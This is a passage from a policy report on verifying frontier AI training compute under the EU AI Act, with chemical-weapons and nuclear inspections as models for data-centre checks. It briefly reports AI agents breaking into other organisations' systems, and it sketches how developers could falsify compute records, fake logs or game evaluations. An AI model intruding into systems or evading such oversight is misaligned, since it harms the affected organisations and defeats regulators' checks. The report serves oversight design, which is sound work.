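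*Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, creates a presumption that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe such risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the EU market. The developer ("provider" in the Act) may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate other models on different criteria. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

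The threshold applies to cumulative compute. A recital in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages, which the wording of BIS's 2024 reporting proposal might have allowed.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that they will pass it. Annex XI, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the developer to record the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption in a technical file. The developer keeps this file and gives it to the Commission on request.

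### Two ways to count

The guidelines let developers estimate compute from their chips, with the formula given earlier, or from the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to correct the weights.

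Take the customer that rented 10,000 chips for 60 days and performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose it used them to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The second method gives:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

The two methods use different records, so a developer that wanted to hide this run would have to falsify both its chip usage and its account of the training data. Suppose it tries, writes 8 × 10²⁴ in its technical file, and does not notify the Commission.

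### The Commission's four powers

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical file and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. In this example, the Commission could ask for the developer's cloud invoices, which would show 14.4 million chip-hours. If the chips performed only 8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, they ran at about 15% of their peak speed, less than half of what a well-run training cluster achieves. The developer would have to explain the low figure, which might have an innocent cause, such as chips that sat idle or served a chatbot.

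EU courts review such requests. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement in a cartel investigation, because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. A request to explain a gap between an invoice and a technical file would be easier to defend than a general inquiry into a company's use of AI.

If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every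 level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Such access would only partly answer the question about compute. An evaluator with the weights can count the parameters but cannot tell how many tokens the developer used for training. A model with 300 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 5.6 trillion tokens, so the evaluator would still need training logs or an admission from the developer.

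Article 93 covers what the Commission can make a developer do. The Commission can request that a developer comply with the Act's duties, take measures to reduce a risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the procedural rules also let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

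Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine for refusing to report under the US Defense Production Act is $200,000. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request is an offence by itself. The developer in the example could therefore be fined for withholding its invoices even if the Commission never established how much compute it had used.

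### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the date as August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. The power to enforce matters, since Stan reports that the Commission spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June.

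The procedural rules took effect on 10 August. Two weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had introduced a larger set of amendments. It postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk products but did not change the four powers over models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, and in the Omnibus's new rules for AI products, a company may decline a "simple request" and has to answer only a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction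 and Article 101 punishes any failure to comply, so the Commission has the stronger argument, but a developer facing a large fine would argue that the title made the request optional.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents.

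The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, which makes training harder to check. A company that trained an enormous model and kept it for its own researchers could argue that it had nothing to notify. The Commission would correctly answer that the duty to notify starts before release, but this assumes that the company intends to release the model in the EU. The gap matters in practice because developers now keep some of their strongest models internal.

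In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further requests for information in November. It also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to go on to evaluations and fines. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute, since the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

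That capacity is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, and their work covers far more than compute. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Safeguards for the developer

Under Article 78, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only "strictly necessary" data, must secure it against attack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

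The duty to delete has no fixed deadline. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Officials could therefore justify keeping a developer's file for most of a decade. A compute figure loses much of its commercial value in that time, but a chip inventory or a description of how the company secures its weights might stay useful to a thief for longer.

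The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Before appointing one, it must consider shared ownership, staff and funding, and any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, probably because most people who can evaluate the largest models have worked for their makers. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security protocols. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end an appointment on that ground only if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its case.

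The provision most uncomfortable for developers lets the Commission require them to switch off any logs that record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense, because a developer that can watch a test can train its model to pass it. But companies also use access logs to notice when someone is copying their model weights. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep a replacement log. It should require one, held by an independent body until the evaluation ends.

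Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file but may not share the contents with the developer. This arrangement would protect a cloud company whose customer records had ended up in the file, although a company that volunteers records accepts that the developer's outside lawyers and experts may read them.

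A fined developer can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. No judge reviews a request before the developer has to answer it, but a developer that thinks a request is unlawful can sue to annul it and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

### Personal data and trade secrets

Facebook took that route in 2020, when the Commission, during a competition investigation, ordered it to hand over every document containing certain search terms. The company complained that the terms would catch private details about its employees. The president of the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, suspended the order for sensitive documents until the two sides had set up a virtual data room. Officials could examine the documents there, and Facebook's lawyers could comment before any were added to the file. In 2023 the General Court upheld the Commission's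 request, including this arrangement. Officials could use a similar room for cluster logs that contain the names of engineers or customers.

The GDPR gives a developer no general right to refuse the Commission's requests, because a duty under EU law is a valid ground for disclosing personal data, unlike the American demands described earlier. The developer must still send no more personal data than the request requires. The Commission follows a parallel law for EU institutions, Regulation 2018/1725, which requires it to collect only the personal data it needs, use it for the stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary.

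These limits have little effect on counting operations or chip-hours, but they matter much more for training data and users' conversations, and possibly for model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since people can sometimes extract the data from it. An official who copied the weights might therefore be collecting many people's personal data, so it would be better to examine the weights on the developer's machines.

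The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it so. The amount of compute a developer uses for training will often qualify. But the directive does not override laws that require disclosure to public authorities, so the Commission may still obtain the figure, though secrecy limits what it may do with it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences. The authorities can see the full technical file, firms that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

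### When officials want to enter

None of the four powers over models allows officials to enter a data centre. But European courts have developed detailed rules on business inspections, mostly in cartel cases, and the Omnibus has now brought those rules into the AI Act.

In *Hoechst* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, although officials could not act arbitrarily or disproportionately. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, gave companies more protection in *Colas Est v. France* (2002). In November 1985, French inspectors had raided 56 road-building companies at once and seized several thousand documents without a judge's permission. Three of the companies complained, and the Court held that a company's offices can count as its "home" under the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that France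 had violated the Convention because the law gave inspectors very wide powers with too few safeguards.

Six months later the Court of Justice took account of that ruling in *Roquette Frères*. The Commission suspected the French starch maker of joining a cartel, and French officials asked a local judge to authorise help with an inspection. The judge agreed, the company appealed, and France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice how much such a judge should check. The Court answered that a national judge must make sure that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions and how serious the infringement would be. The judge may not demand the Commission's evidence or decide whether the inspection is necessary, which only the EU courts can review.

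European law does not always require a warrant for an inspection. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because officials had inspected a bakery company without a warrant and no court could properly review the inspection afterwards. A year later, in *Deutsche Bahn*, the Court of Justice accepted Commission inspections without a warrant because the EU courts can review them fully. American law is stricter about timing. Under *Barlow's* and *Patel*, officials generally need a judge's approval, or must give the business a chance to seek a judge's review, before it has to comply.

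The Omnibus follows *Roquette Frères* closely. Its new Article 75a lets the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge applies the *Roquette* test. But the power applies only to AI systems, meaning finished products, and only to some of them. It mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

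*Deutsche Bahn* suggests that the AI Office could not use an inspection of a chatbot to look for evidence about a training run. The Court annulled two of the three inspection decisions in that case because the Commission had briefed its officials beforehand on a separate suspicion that the first decision did not mention. If inspectors came across a suspicious training log by accident, they could still open a new inquiry into it.

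Article 75a covers the premises "of the operator concerned", which would include a data centre that Google owns in Finland. If OpenAI rents chips in another company's data centre, it is far from clear that the building counts as OpenAI's premises. The power does not extend to a cluster in Texas.

### The energy reports

The EU does place one reporting duty directly on data centres. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, a site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report its energy use, water use, equipment capacity and data traffic each year. The European Commission's *Energy-efficient, sustainable data centres* describes the database that holds the reported data.

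At the power consumption given earlier for 20,000 H100s, 500 kilowatts can run about 400 of them. The duty therefore starts well below the threshold of the American rule on overseas data centres, which is about 760 H100s. But annual totals are too coarse to reveal a training run. At a third of peak speed, 20,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days and use roughly 10 gigawatt-hours, less than 5% of what they would consume in a year of continuous work. An owner could hide that use in ordinary growth. The traffic figures might help a little, since training needs far less outside traffic than serving users does.

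The public sees only combined figures. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured a clause that makes all information about individual data centres confidential. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows that the clause's wording is nearly identical to Microsoft's proposal. Ten legal scholars told the investigators that the clause may violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called it "unlawful" and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Pacheco (2026), in *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law*, reports that the dispute has since spread to planned rules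 on rating data centres.

The lobbying does not by itself make the clause wrong. A competitor could use detailed figures for a site to judge how fast a company is expanding, and a saboteur could use them to identify the most important buildings. But a blanket rule treats a site's annual water use and its network traffic as equally sensitive. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, takes the better view in IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret* that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Publishing energy and water totals while withholding traffic and equipment capacity would answer most of the environmental complaint and reveal little about AI work.

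### The company the Commission cannot ask

The Commission can question the developer that trained a model, and national governments and the Commission receive annual energy figures from the data centre. Neither lets the Commission ask the compute provider how many chips the developer rented and for how long. In the example, the AI Office would see only the invoices the developer chose to send. If the developer had split the run between two cloud companies and sent only one company's bill, nothing in the Act would let the office check with the other. Google and Amazon both develop models and rent out chips, but Article 91 covers only their compliance as developers, not what they know about their customers.

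Other EU laws let the Commission question more companies than the AI Act does. In cartel cases it can demand information from any company, suspected or not. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it can also question other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. A similar power in Article 91, limited to the types and number of chips a named developer used and for how many hours, would let the AI Office compare the developer's account with its compute provider's. The compute provider already has those figures for billing, and they reveal no code, data or weights.

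A power to enter data centres would add less, because developers train many of the largest models outside the EU, where European officials could not enter without the host country's consent. The Commission has more influence over a foreign developer through its power to keep a model off the European market. It could use that power to insist on records from the developer's American cloud company, if their contract allowed the disclosure. But a developer that trains on its own chips in Texas would still be the only source for its figures.

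## Inspecting private plants: the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

European officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees, but it has agreed to similar inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit American companies that have never made a weapon and have many trade secrets.

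No treaty gives anyone comparable access to AI data centres, but several proposals for such a treaty borrow from the Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends audits of major data centres and OPCW-style visits to sites suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the American law that implements the Convention as a precedent for binding private industry to an AI treaty.

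### Declarations, routine visits and challenges

The Convention bans chemical weapons but allows ordinary industry to operate, because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly according to how much commercial use they have. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Governments report each year's activity within 90 days of the end of that year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and submit plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year they cover.

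Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants to check the figures. These routine inspections follow fixed limits, which BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets out for American companies:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Phosgene |
| Yearly amount that makes a site open to inspection | 100 grams | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 200 tonnes |
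| Notice to the US government | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 120 hours before they reach the plant |
| Longest visit | Set for each site | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Most visits a year | Set for each site | Two per site | Two per site and 20 in the whole country |

A challenge inspection can take place at any site, declared or not. To request one, a member country accuses another of breaking the treaty and names the site. The OPCW sends a team unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. To prevent spying, the team may not include anyone from the accusing or the accused country.

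Under the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team lands. The two sides may then argue over the site's boundary. Meanwhile, inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. The government must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing, so five days can pass between notice and entry. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

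### A visit to an ink factory

Suppose a company in Ohio makes ink using 30 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is also used to make mustard gas. That is well above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. The OPCW tells the State Department that a team will arrive in two days. The department has six hours to send the company a written notice with the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the plant. BIS, which runs the industry inspections, asks whether the company consents. If the company has not agreed within four hours, BIS asks a judge for a warrant.

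BIS also offers to send a free advance team. The company should accept, because it does most of the work of protecting its secrets before the inspectors arrive. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests removing sensitive papers, blacking out irrelevant parts of records, covering equipment, logging off computers, and planning a route that avoids sensitive areas. BIS will treat information as confidential only if the company identifies it as such.

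A BIS team escorts the inspectors throughout, and an FBI agent accompanies them. The law bars staff from the EPA and the federal workplace-safety agency from joining the visit, so a company need not fear that it will turn into a pollution inspection.

The plant's managers first brief the inspectors for up to three hours and usually drive them around the site. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery point through the storage tanks and reaction vessels to the waste treatment area. They may take photographs, interview staff, and look at other parts of the site to clear up ambiguities. If they ask to see a room that seems unrelated to their task, the leader of the BIS team decides whether the request is reasonable.

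Inspectors also look for signs of work on Schedule 1 weapons. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists blast protection, decontamination equipment, armed guards and unusual metals in the pipes as such signs, although an American plant may have innocent reasons for some of them.

Most of the checking is bookkeeping. The inspectors ask for a "material balance" covering the current year and the three before it. For a plant that buys its thiodiglycol, the sum is:

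opening stock + deliveries = amount used + closing stock

If the plant began the year with 4 tonnes, received 30 and used 29, it should have 5 left. If the inspectors find only 3 in the tanks, the managers have to explain the missing 2 tonnes. Spills, waste and residue in drums often account for small differences.

The visit ends within 96 hours unless BIS and the inspectors agree to extend it. Within another day, the inspectors review their written preliminary findings with BIS and the company, and both team leaders sign them. The final report follows about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and the company gets at least seven working days to comment. The company must tell BIS how much the visit cost.

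### The facility agreement and managed access

A site that inspectors will visit repeatedly usually has a facility agreement, a contract between the US government and the OPCW about that one plant. It lists the areas, equipment, computers, records and samples that inspectors may and may not examine. Schedule 1 sites must have one. The ink factory would get one unless both the company and the OPCW thought it unnecessary. The company could help prepare the agreement and could normally watch the negotiations. Agreeing on these limits in advance avoids disputes when inspectors arrive, such as whether a control room is part of the plant.

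Managed access rules let a site hide sensitive things from inspectors while still proving that it complies. The Convention sets out the method most fully for challenge inspections. A government may cover equipment, switch off displays, let only one inspector into a room, or have the team pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a storeroom from the doorway.

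Similar limits apply to what inspectors take away. The plant's owner or operator decides who draws a sample, and the laboratory normally tests it only for undeclared chemicals on the schedules, so the test does not reveal the recipe for the ink. Records the inspectors read stay at the plant unless the company agrees otherwise. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may not write down information they notice by chance that is irrelevant to the treaty, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up on site.

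However, the company cannot check that an inspector has obeyed. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, the inspection team's papers have the same protection as a diplomat's, so BIS may not search an inspector's notebook when the team leaves. The United States can reject an individual inspector in advance, but not after it receives notice of a visit.

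### Consent and warrants

Congress wrote these rules into US law in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. An owner may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason" (GovInfo, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). The government then needs a warrant, and which type depends on the kind of inspection.

For a routine inspection, officials need only an administrative warrant, which doesn't require them to suspect the company of anything. They tell the judge how the OPCW chose the site and swear that the plant is one that has to report, that the visit has a proper purpose, and that it will stay within the yearly and hourly limits. For a Schedule 3 plant, they must also swear that the OPCW picked it at random, using set weights. The judge can grant the warrant without hearing from the company. This process is close to the neutral plan that the Supreme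 Court asked for in *Barlow's*.

A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, with probable cause to believe that someone has broken the Act. The warrant may be hard to get, because a foreign government might base its accusation on a satellite picture or a secret informant and share none of the evidence, or too little to satisfy an American judge. The Convention lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but a country that gives less than full access must still try to settle the accusation in some other way.

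Once the government has a warrant, refusing entry can cost a company up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly refuses risks a year in prison.

Congress also barred the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for the Act's purposes in exchange for a federal contract or "any benefit from the United States". By contrast, a foreign data centre gets chips under a BIS export licence by agreeing to inspections. If an AI treaty came with the same clause, the government might be unable to require a company to consent to inspections in order to get a licence to run a large cluster in Virginia.

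Two other parts of the Act weaken the treaty. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, whereas the Convention allows a government to manage inspectors' access on those grounds but not to keep them out. The Act also bars samples from leaving the United States for analysis. Inspectors can still test a sample at the plant, but if the result is disputed, other countries have to trust a laboratory on American soil. Any other country could claim the same privilege, and the United States would have little standing to object.

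### When a secret gets out

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organisation can punish staff who break these agreements and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. But under the Convention the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so it would not have to compensate a company whose trade secrets an inspector sold.

Congress filled this gap by making the US government liable. The Act, available in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998), lets a company sue the government over a secret that an inspector took or disclosed. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, which normally protects it from such claims. The company has to produce enough evidence to make the leak plausible, and the government must then disprove it. Among other things, the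 court considers whether the same technology turned up elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The company must give a year's notice before suing, and American diplomats try to get redress during that year.

The government can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A foreign company that encouraged the leak faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on loans from American banks. A country that did so faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president may waive them. American officials who knowingly reveal confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years.

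BIS's *Confidential Business Information* defines the term broadly to include prices, research, plant designs and the quantity of any chemical a company uses. The public cannot normally get such information under the Freedom of Information Act, but congressional committees can ask for it, and so can other agencies that want it to enforce "any other law". So although the EPA may not send anyone to the ink factory, it might later see what the inspectors found there. An AI company would likewise worry that the Federal Trade Commission might see what inspectors found.

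The record so far is good. In November 2008, BIS marked the hundredth inspection of American industry and said there had been "no reported loss of proprietary or confidential business information" (BIS 2008). Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, so they averaged about 12 visits a year. BIS was praising its own programme, and a company may never learn that a rival has its trade secrets. But the Act also requires the president to tell Congress each year about any company that claims to have lost trade secrets, so a complaint would have been hard to hide.

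### The constitutional argument

Lawyers had debated such visits for a decade before Congress acted. In 1988 Edward Tanzman, of Argonne National Laboratory, argued in the *Yale Journal of International Law* that properly limited arms-control inspections could be constitutional even without a warrant. *Burger* had just widened the warrant exception for closely regulated industries, which gave his argument some support. In 1995 Tanzman, the law professor Barry Kellman and David Gualtieri argued in the *Harvard International Law Journal* that inspectors could verify a treaty without endangering business secrets.

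Ronald Rotunda, a constitutional scholar, thought the Convention raised serious problems. Its opponents complained that foreigners would search American businesses without suspecting them of anything, and that the loss of a trade secret would be a taking of property without compensation. John Yoo, a law professor, added in 1998 that international inspectors would exercise federal power without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

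Congress met most of the critics' demands by requiring warrants where owners refuse consent and making the government pay for lost secrets. Yoo's objection is harder to answer, but the Act weakens it because the inspectors cannot compel anyone to do anything. American officials authorise each visit, ask the judge for the warrant, and settle disputes over access.

This compromise left Tanzman's original question unanswered, because inspections under a statute that requires warrants don't test whether the government could inspect without them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the inspections either. Its best-known decision on the Act, *Bond v. United States* (2014), held that the criminal ban did not cover a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle. After *Patel*, the drafters of an AI treaty would be unwise to rely on warrantless entry, and they would lose little by copying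 the 1998 Act.

Industry support for inspections may matter more than the constitutional limits on them. The main American chemical manufacturers' association supported the Convention. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectors. AI developers are more like the drug companies, since nearly all the value of their product is in information that a thief could copy.

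### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses managed access. Under the Additional Protocol, which took effect in the United States in 2009, its inspectors can visit places that hold no declared nuclear material. US federal regulations (eCFR) let hosts remove papers and cover equipment to protect company secrets, much as in a chemical plant. Hosts may also hide anything that would help another country build a nuclear bomb. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because an inspector who learned how a developer trained a dangerous model could take that knowledge back to their own country.

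The IAEA can check for undeclared nuclear work without waiting for one country to accuse another. GovInfo (2017) reproduces a definition that covers places the agency itself selects for this purpose. This is a better model for AI than the challenge inspection, which governments have been reluctant to use because it amounts to a public accusation. The United States can still exclude sites from the Protocol on national-security grounds.

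*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites another precedent in New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, mainly to count missiles, bombers and warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Counting chips in closed servers is a similar task. But New START applied to military bases, which had no private owner who could refuse consent or sue.

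Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of which have advanced AI chips. It calculates that inspecting those chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections, or less. Companies have built many more data centres since then, but still only a small number of them have clusters large enough to train a leading model.

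### Why a training run is harder to inspect than a chemical

Chemicals leave traces that can last for years. In 1992 investigators collected soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked four years earlier, and a British laboratory found remains of sarin and mustard gas in it. A company that wanted to hide such work at a factory would have to clean the pipes, drains and soil, and might still leave detectable traces.

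A training run leaves almost no physical trace. If the operator switches the chips to a chatbot service, the racks look the same, and the evidence is in logs and saved files that the operator controls. Both the two days' notice that the ink factory received and the five days before a challenge inspection would be far too long. In that time, an operator could delete the files, write false logs and run an innocent workload to make the logs look convincing.

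An even bigger difference is that a model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place, whereas stealing 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol leaves 2 tonnes less in the tank. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills one terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. An employee could also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, because the Convention's exit checks do not cover pockets.

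Bookkeeping does work for chips, because they are physical objects with serial numbers. The chips present last year, plus deliveries, should equal the chips removed plus those present now. Inspectors could also draw up a balance for chip-hours:

number of chips × hours = hours logged for each customer + idle hours

A cluster of 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the logs account for 165 million. The missing 10 million are less than 6% of the total, but at a third of peak speed they are enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. Inspectors would therefore need far more exact records than a chemical plant keeps. Even a perfect balance would show only that the operator had labelled every hour, not that the labels were true. A chemist can check a drum's label by testing the contents, but inspectors can check a past hour of computing only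 if the operator kept evidence of it at the time.

### What a data-centre inspector could borrow

Much of the procedure used at the ink factory would also work for AI chips if inspectors only wanted to know where the chips are and how many there are. A facility agreement could let inspectors see specified halls, equipment lists and delivery records, but not code, training data or model weights. Escorts would keep inspectors on the agreed route. Covers could hide the cooling design, the network layout, and cages that belong to other customers.

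Random selection would also carry over to AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check a few chips or racks of their choosing to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Such visits reveal little about the company's business, but they depend on monitoring equipment that both sides trust, which does not yet exist on any large scale.

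The Convention's rules on inspection equipment are a useful start. Inspectors may bring only equipment from an approved list, and the host may check at the border that each item matches its description. Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and must ask its staff to do so. These rules would suit a camera or a serial-number scanner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says international inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves the building as highly feasible within two years.

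A device that plugs into the cluster is more worrying, because a host can confirm that it is the approved type and still not know whether its software will copy the weights. The American rule on samples, though inconvenient for chemical inspections, makes good sense here. The device should operate inside the building, send out only an agreed result, and never leave.

Inspectors at the ink factory can check the chemical without using the computers that hold secrets about it. In a data centre, the computers hold both the secrets and the workloads that inspectors might want to check. If the computers were logged off or covered, inspectors could only count the hardware.

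Compensation for leaks should carry over, because it would give companies a reason to let inspectors in. But it would be a much larger promise, since the government would in effect be insuring models that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. Leaks would also be difficult to prove. If a rival released a similar model six months after an inspection, that would be weak evidence of theft, because AI developers regularly match one another that quickly without stealing anything.

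Visits to declared sites also won't find undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres with infrared satellite images and suppliers' records, then inspecting suspicious sites, though it says a well-concealed site would be hard to find this way. In the United States, the rules in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* also cover undeclared sites, but if the owner refuses entry, the government needs a criminal warrant. It can get one for nerve gas because making nerve gas is a crime. Training a large model is legal, so before the government could get such a warrant for an AI cluster, Congress would have to make it a crime to exceed the treaty's limit or to hide a cluster.

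## Checking a computation without seeing its contents

Inspectors can't tell how a firm has used its chips by counting them, and reading the files on them would reveal far more than inspectors should see. Engineers have proposed several ways to check a computation without exposing its contents. In most of them, the firm or a device monitoring its machines produces evidence while the computation runs, and the regulator later receives a short result such as "pass".

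The regulator needs to know that the declared work ran as the firm described it and that nothing else ran alongside it. A method that establishes one of these well is often nearly useless for the other.

### Recognising training from outside

Training is hard to disguise because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. Correcting the weights takes about twice as many operations as processing the text, and training does both. A firm can spread out this energy use but can't avoid it.

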